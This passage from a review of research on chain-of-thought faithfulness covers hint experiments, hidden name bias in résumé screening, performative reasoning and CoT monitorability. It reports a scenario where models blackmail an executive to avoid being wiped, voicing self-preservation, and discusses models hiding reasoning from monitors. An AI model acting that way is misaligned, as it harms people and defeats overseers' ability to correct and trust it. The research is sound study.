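| Predetermined: the model would almost always write its way to the same answer | A routine step in a problem the model always solves | Force an answer without any reasoning; if it is wrong, the model needs the written work as a whole |
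| Decorative: the model doesn't use the step | A recheck after the answer has settled | Force an answer before the step, then corrupt the step and everything that repeats it; neither changes the answer |

When editing a step doesn't change the answer, the chain may also be leaving out some of the model's computation. In another example from Barez and colleagues, a model miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then adds 13 to the other sides without comment and gets the right perimeter. Editing the 16 would probably not change the answer, so the line is unimportant, and the chain doesn't show where the 13 came from.

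### Stated motives in the blackmail scenario

In the blackmail scenario that Macar and colleagues studied, the model plays Alex, an AI with access to a company's email. Alex learns from the messages that the company will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Some models then threaten to expose him. Their reasoning includes statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", so a reader could easily conclude that self-preservation caused the blackmail.

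Resampling gave little support for this. Self-preservation statements were the least resilient sentences in all four models and disappeared for good after about one to four rounds of removal. When they were absent from the whole chain, the distribution of outcomes differed by only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. If half of all rollouts ended in blackmail, a divergence of 0.002 nats would mean a change of about three percentage points in the blackmail rate. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects, though the measure probably overstates them, as discussed earlier. On-policy replacements for the self-preservation statements also made little difference.

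With 100 rollouts on each side and two common outcomes, sampling noise alone produces an average divergence of about 0.01. Scores well below that suggest that nearly all the rollouts ended the same way, or that the calculation smoothed the counts. The contrast between these tiny scores and those of planning sentences is therefore more informative than the absolute numbers.

Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't claim to have settled whether the models act to preserve themselves. Their edits remove the statement of the motive, but the emails about the shutdown stay in the prompt, where they can still influence every later sentence. Rewriting the emails to keep the affair but remove the plan to replace Alex would test the motive more directly. The experiment does show that a researcher can't cite these sentences as the cause of the blackmail just because the model wrote them.

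### Hints that the reasoning never mentions

Hints let a researcher control the hidden cause. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with or without a line such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They ran each version 100 times and kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each one, they picked a chain that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they moved its reasoning to a prompt without the hint:

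1. Cut the chain after its first sentence.
2. Place that text after the original question, with the hint removed.
3. Generate 100 rollouts and count how many give the hinted answer.
4. Repeat with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

The rate of the hinted answer usually climbed gradually, and no single sentence was responsible. The unhinted model also didn't immediately notice a problem with the reasoning and backtrack. Across all the chains, "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. The hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and the bias accumulates.

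Some of the climb in the hinted answer's probability would occur without any hint. The selected chains all ended in the hinted answer, and a model becomes more likely to finish with a chain's answer as it receives more of that chain. A useful control would be chains in which an unhinted model reached the same wrong answer. If their curves looked the same, the gradual climb would be typical of wrong answers in general. The drop in "Wait" doesn't depend on this selection, so it is cleaner evidence that the hint changed the reasoning, provided the hinted chains weren't just shorter.

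A related method separates the hint's effect through the text from its effect around the text. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava collect one chain written without the hint and one written with it, then combine them with the two prompts:

Direct effect = P(hinted answer | hint, unhinted chain) − P(hinted answer | no hint, unhinted chain)

Indirect effect = P(hinted answer | no hint, hinted chain) − P(hinted answer | no hint, unhinted chain)

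Suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with neither the hint nor the hinted chain, 0.30 with only the hint, and 0.45 with only the hinted chain. The hint's direct effect is then 0.20 and its indirect effect is 0.35, so more of its influence passes through the written reasoning, even if that reasoning never mentions the hint.

The experiments covered three instruction-tuned models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of reasoning questions. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect differed clearly from zero for every model and task. The direct effect generally dominated when the hint was metadata that gave away the answer, while the indirect effect generally dominated when black squares marked the suggested option. A hint can therefore affect the answer partly through a chain of thought that doesn't disclose it, and how much of the effect goes through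 the chain depends on the hint.

When the indirect effect is measured with a finished chain, the model may simply copy the chain's conclusion. The sentence-by-sentence version avoids this weakness. In the curves from Macar and colleagues, the rate begins to rise well before the end of the chain, which copying can't explain.

Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many chains omit a hint because they compress the reasoning, and that sampling more chains will reveal it. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it was close to 0.9 for Gemma-3-4B, but below 0.5 for the other two small models. Even if each chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 would mention it 89% of the time. A researcher who can sample repeatedly would then usually find the hint, but someone reading a single chain would miss it 87% of the time.

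### When a cue leaves the steps nothing to change

Du and colleagues measured how a cue changes the importance of individual steps. They used 100 anecdotes from Scruples, a collection in which a community has judged whether each anecdote's author behaved badly. The community strongly agreed that the author was in the wrong in all 100, and the cue suggested the opposite. With thinking mode on, Qwen3-1.7B gave the suggested answer 37% of the time without the cue and 95% with it.

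By the 0.1 threshold described earlier, 58% of responses without the cue contained at least one consequential step, compared with only 15% of responses with it. The pattern also held for anecdotes on which the model hadn't already agreed with the cue. In one response, the probability of the final answer stayed near 1.0 throughout, so even a step that mentioned the cue could hardly have raised it.

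This is largely because the answer is nearly certain from the start, so no step can add much to its probability. The result is good evidence that the cue determines the answer in advance, but, as in the earlier Boolean example, it doesn't show that the model ignores its reasoning.

The gradual bias that Macar and colleagues found need not conflict with this, because the experiments keep different things fixed. Du and colleagues leave the cue in the prompt for every rollout, so it can lead the model back to the same answer from almost any point. Macar and colleagues remove the hint, and the bias in the text becomes visible only then. One chain could have no consequential steps by the first method and still carry a strong bias by the second. A low advantage throughout a chain is therefore a reason to look for a cause in the prompt.

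### Bias in résumé screening

A candidate's name can be the hidden cause of a hiring decision. Macar and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job, using eight prompts on which its answers varied (it said yes 46% of the time on average). Each résumé came in four versions that differed only in the candidate's name, which was stereotypically that of a Black or white man or woman. As described earlier, they grouped similar sentences from many chains and measured how much each group changed the chance of an interview.

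The sentences that pushed the model most strongly toward rejection included remarks that a candidate's earlier role was more senior. Facts unrelated to the job, such as speaking two languages, often hurt the candidate too. Resampling separated these influences from sentences that only report a decision. The model rejected the candidate 99% of the time when it wrote "Therefore, the answer is no," but that sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

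The model almost never mentioned race or gender, but the names on the résumés affected which sentences it wrote. Sentences that raised the chance of an interview appeared somewhat more often for Black women than for white men (correlation 0.25, p = 0.004), which matched the direction of the bias in its decisions. In a separate regression, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect, and the result was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

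The 77.5% figure is weaker evidence than the resampling results. The correlation is modest, and the regression uses only whether a sentence appeared, so a sentence that merely states the decision can seem to explain it. Still, the experiment shows how a bias can affect a decision through reasoning that looks ordinary. Seniority is a legitimate consideration, and nobody reading one chain could tell that the model would have mentioned it less often for someone else. Detecting the bias took hundreds of chains with the names swapped.

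### Reasoning after the answer has settled

A model can also keep deliberating in writing when it no longer has anything to decide. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, call this performative reasoning. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions with four options, and tried to predict the model's final answer from partial chains in three ways:

- An attention probe reads the model's activations at all the tokens so far, learns which tokens to weight most heavily, and gives a probability for each option. Simpler probes that read one token at a time did little better than chance.
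- Forced answers work as in the truncation tests described earlier.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the partial text and reports which answer it indicates, or "N/A" if it doesn't indicate one.

If the probe and the forced answers are right long before the monitor is, the model has settled on an answer that isn't yet evident from the text. Boppana and colleagues compare how fast each method's accuracy rises along the chain. A difference near zero means the text and the model's internal state become informative at the same pace.

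| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answers and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident in R1's answer from the first step, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, the probe, the forced answers and the monitor all started near chance and improved together. The contrast between easy and hard questions is very strong for R1, but for GPT-OSS the difference on hard questions was still more than half as large as on easy ones.

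Even on hard questions, the model wrote much of its text after it could have stopped. Boppana and colleagues ended R1's reasoning on GPQA-Diamond as soon as the probe's confidence reached 80%, which saved half the tokens and kept 97% of the accuracy. On MMLU-Redux, a 95% threshold saved 68% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy.

They also checked whether moments of doubt are part of the performance. In R1's chains on MMLU-Redux, backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realizations made up 2.0% of steps when the probe was confident throughout and 4.5% otherwise. They conclude that these moments reflect real uncertainty. The difference supports this as a tendency, but such steps still occurred when the probe was confident throughout, and changes in its confidence did not consistently occur near them. A "Wait" is therefore weak evidence that the model was undecided at that point.

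In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared when a model commits to the correct answer with when that answer appears in its chain of thought, using nine open models and seven benchmarks. They detect commitment with the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion from hidden state to token probabilities at earlier layers. They count the model as committed if the correct answer's token gets a probability above 0.3. At each step, they also check whether the correct answer has appeared in the text so far. If the model commits at step 3 of a ten-step chain and the answer first appears at step 8, the two measures disagree at steps 3 to 7, so their agreement is 50%.

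Average agreement was 61.9%, ranging from 4.4% to 91.6% depending on the model and benchmark. Of the mismatches the detectors flagged, 58.0% were steps where the internal signal barely changed, which suggests that the model was still writing after it had committed to an answer. Replacing the text of such steps left accuracy essentially the same (−0.002).

The 61.9% concerns only timing. It isn't the share of steps that are faithful, because a step can be useful and honest before the model has committed to an answer. The measure also tracks only the correct answer, so it can't detect commitment to a wrong one, and it may miss answers that span several tokens. A short answer such as "4" can also appear in the text by coincidence long before the model proposes it.

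Li and colleagues consider a truncation test their cleanest causal evidence. Cutting the chain at one of these apparently idle steps left accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting at a random step. But steps after commitment probably come late in the chain, so the model would have had more reasoning to work with. A fairer comparison would use random steps from similar positions.

### Explanation and monitoring

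Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought doesn't by itself explain a model's behavior. They also distinguish failures by how much harm they do. If a model rationalizes an answer it took from a hint, the chain is actively misleading. If it corrects an error without saying so, the answer is sound but the written reasoning may be wrong. If it uses an unmentioned shortcut alongside the written method, the chain is incomplete but may still be useful once someone has validated it.

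They worry most about people who rely on chains without any validation. Using GPT-4o to classify excerpts from 1,000 papers on chain of thought, they estimate that 21.7% depend on it as an account of the model's internal computation, either in their methods or in an argument about safety. Among medical papers, the share was 14 of 35. (Barez and colleagues had put the overall figure at almost 25% in 2025.)

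The hint and résumé experiments support Barez and colleagues' position, since in both the chain omits a known cause of the model's output. Zaman and Srivastava reply that omission alone doesn't make the written reasoning false or mean that it had no effect on the output, and the indirect effects they measured support that too. The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues now acknowledge that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains are faithful. Both sides also agree that causal tests should accompany any claim that a chain explains a decision.

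Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring even if it is an incomplete record, because it can still reveal an intention to misbehave. Their main argument is that a transformer can return a result from its last layer to its first only as a written token, so any calculation with more sequential steps than the layers can perform must go through the chain of thought. On easier tasks, a model may still tend to write out its reasoning, but it doesn't have to.

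Emmons and colleagues used hard problems to measure legibility and coverage because on easy ones the chain of thought may be a rationalization. However, they assume that the hard problems need written reasoning. Forcing the model to answer each problem without any reasoning would test that assumption.

Several importance measurements support the argument from necessity. R1's forced answers on GPQA-Diamond started near chance, and almost every chain that Du and colleagues measured on AIME had a consequential step. Li and colleagues found that agreement between commitment and text tended to be lower where the chain of thought helped accuracy more (correlation −0.42), which seems to count against the argument. But much of that correlation came from one planning benchmark, and a rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, wasn't statistically significant.

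Necessity is a limited safeguard because, as Korbak and colleagues point out, a model might write down harmless reasoning and keep the incriminating part internal, and some harmful actions may need little reasoning. The experiments above suggest that importance measurements support monitoring for elaborate misbehavior much more than monitoring for bias. A model that blackmails an executive has to work out a threat, and a monitor can read the plan. But a small preference for one candidate over another needs no plan, and each sentence it affects can look reasonable.

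Even when a model needs its chain, the chain may leave out other things the answer depends on. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) notes that truncating or altering steps can show that a model relies on its chain, but not that it relies on nothing else. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes whether the model needs its chain from whether a wrong chain constrains what the model writes next. It tests the second by inserting errors and letting the model continue. The two results can differ because a model that needs its chain may still correct the error.

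Training can also change how much a model relies on its chain of thought. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems with hints. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed wrong hints but seldom mentioned them. To find out whether the hint influenced the answer directly from the prompt or through the chain, the paper changed the hint's value in one or the other and compared how much the answer changed. Modified training methods shifted the influence toward the chain. Measurements of one version of a model may therefore not apply after further training.

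Some evaluations of new models include causal tests, but these usually change the prompt rather than the chain of thought. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares DiffusionGemma, a diffusion-based language model, with the corresponding Gemma model, using tests that Guan and colleagues released in 2025. In one type of test, the evaluators change the model's input, check whether its behavior changes, and see whether a monitor can infer the reason from the chain. The two models were about equally monitorable, even though DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains, which are generally harder to monitor. This type of test measures what a reader can detect, but doesn't show which sentences in the chain, if any, influenced the behavior.

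Scores from such tests can also overstate a monitor's accuracy, according to *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), because the model might have behaved the same way without the intervention. Suppose a model gives a certain answer in 60 of 100 runs without a hint and in 70 of 100 with it. The hint accounts for a net increase of only 10 runs, but a monitor that attributes the answer to the hint in all 70 would get a perfect detection rate. Evaluators can reveal this error by also running the monitor on the unhinted chains and reporting how often it attributes the answer to a hint that wasn't there.
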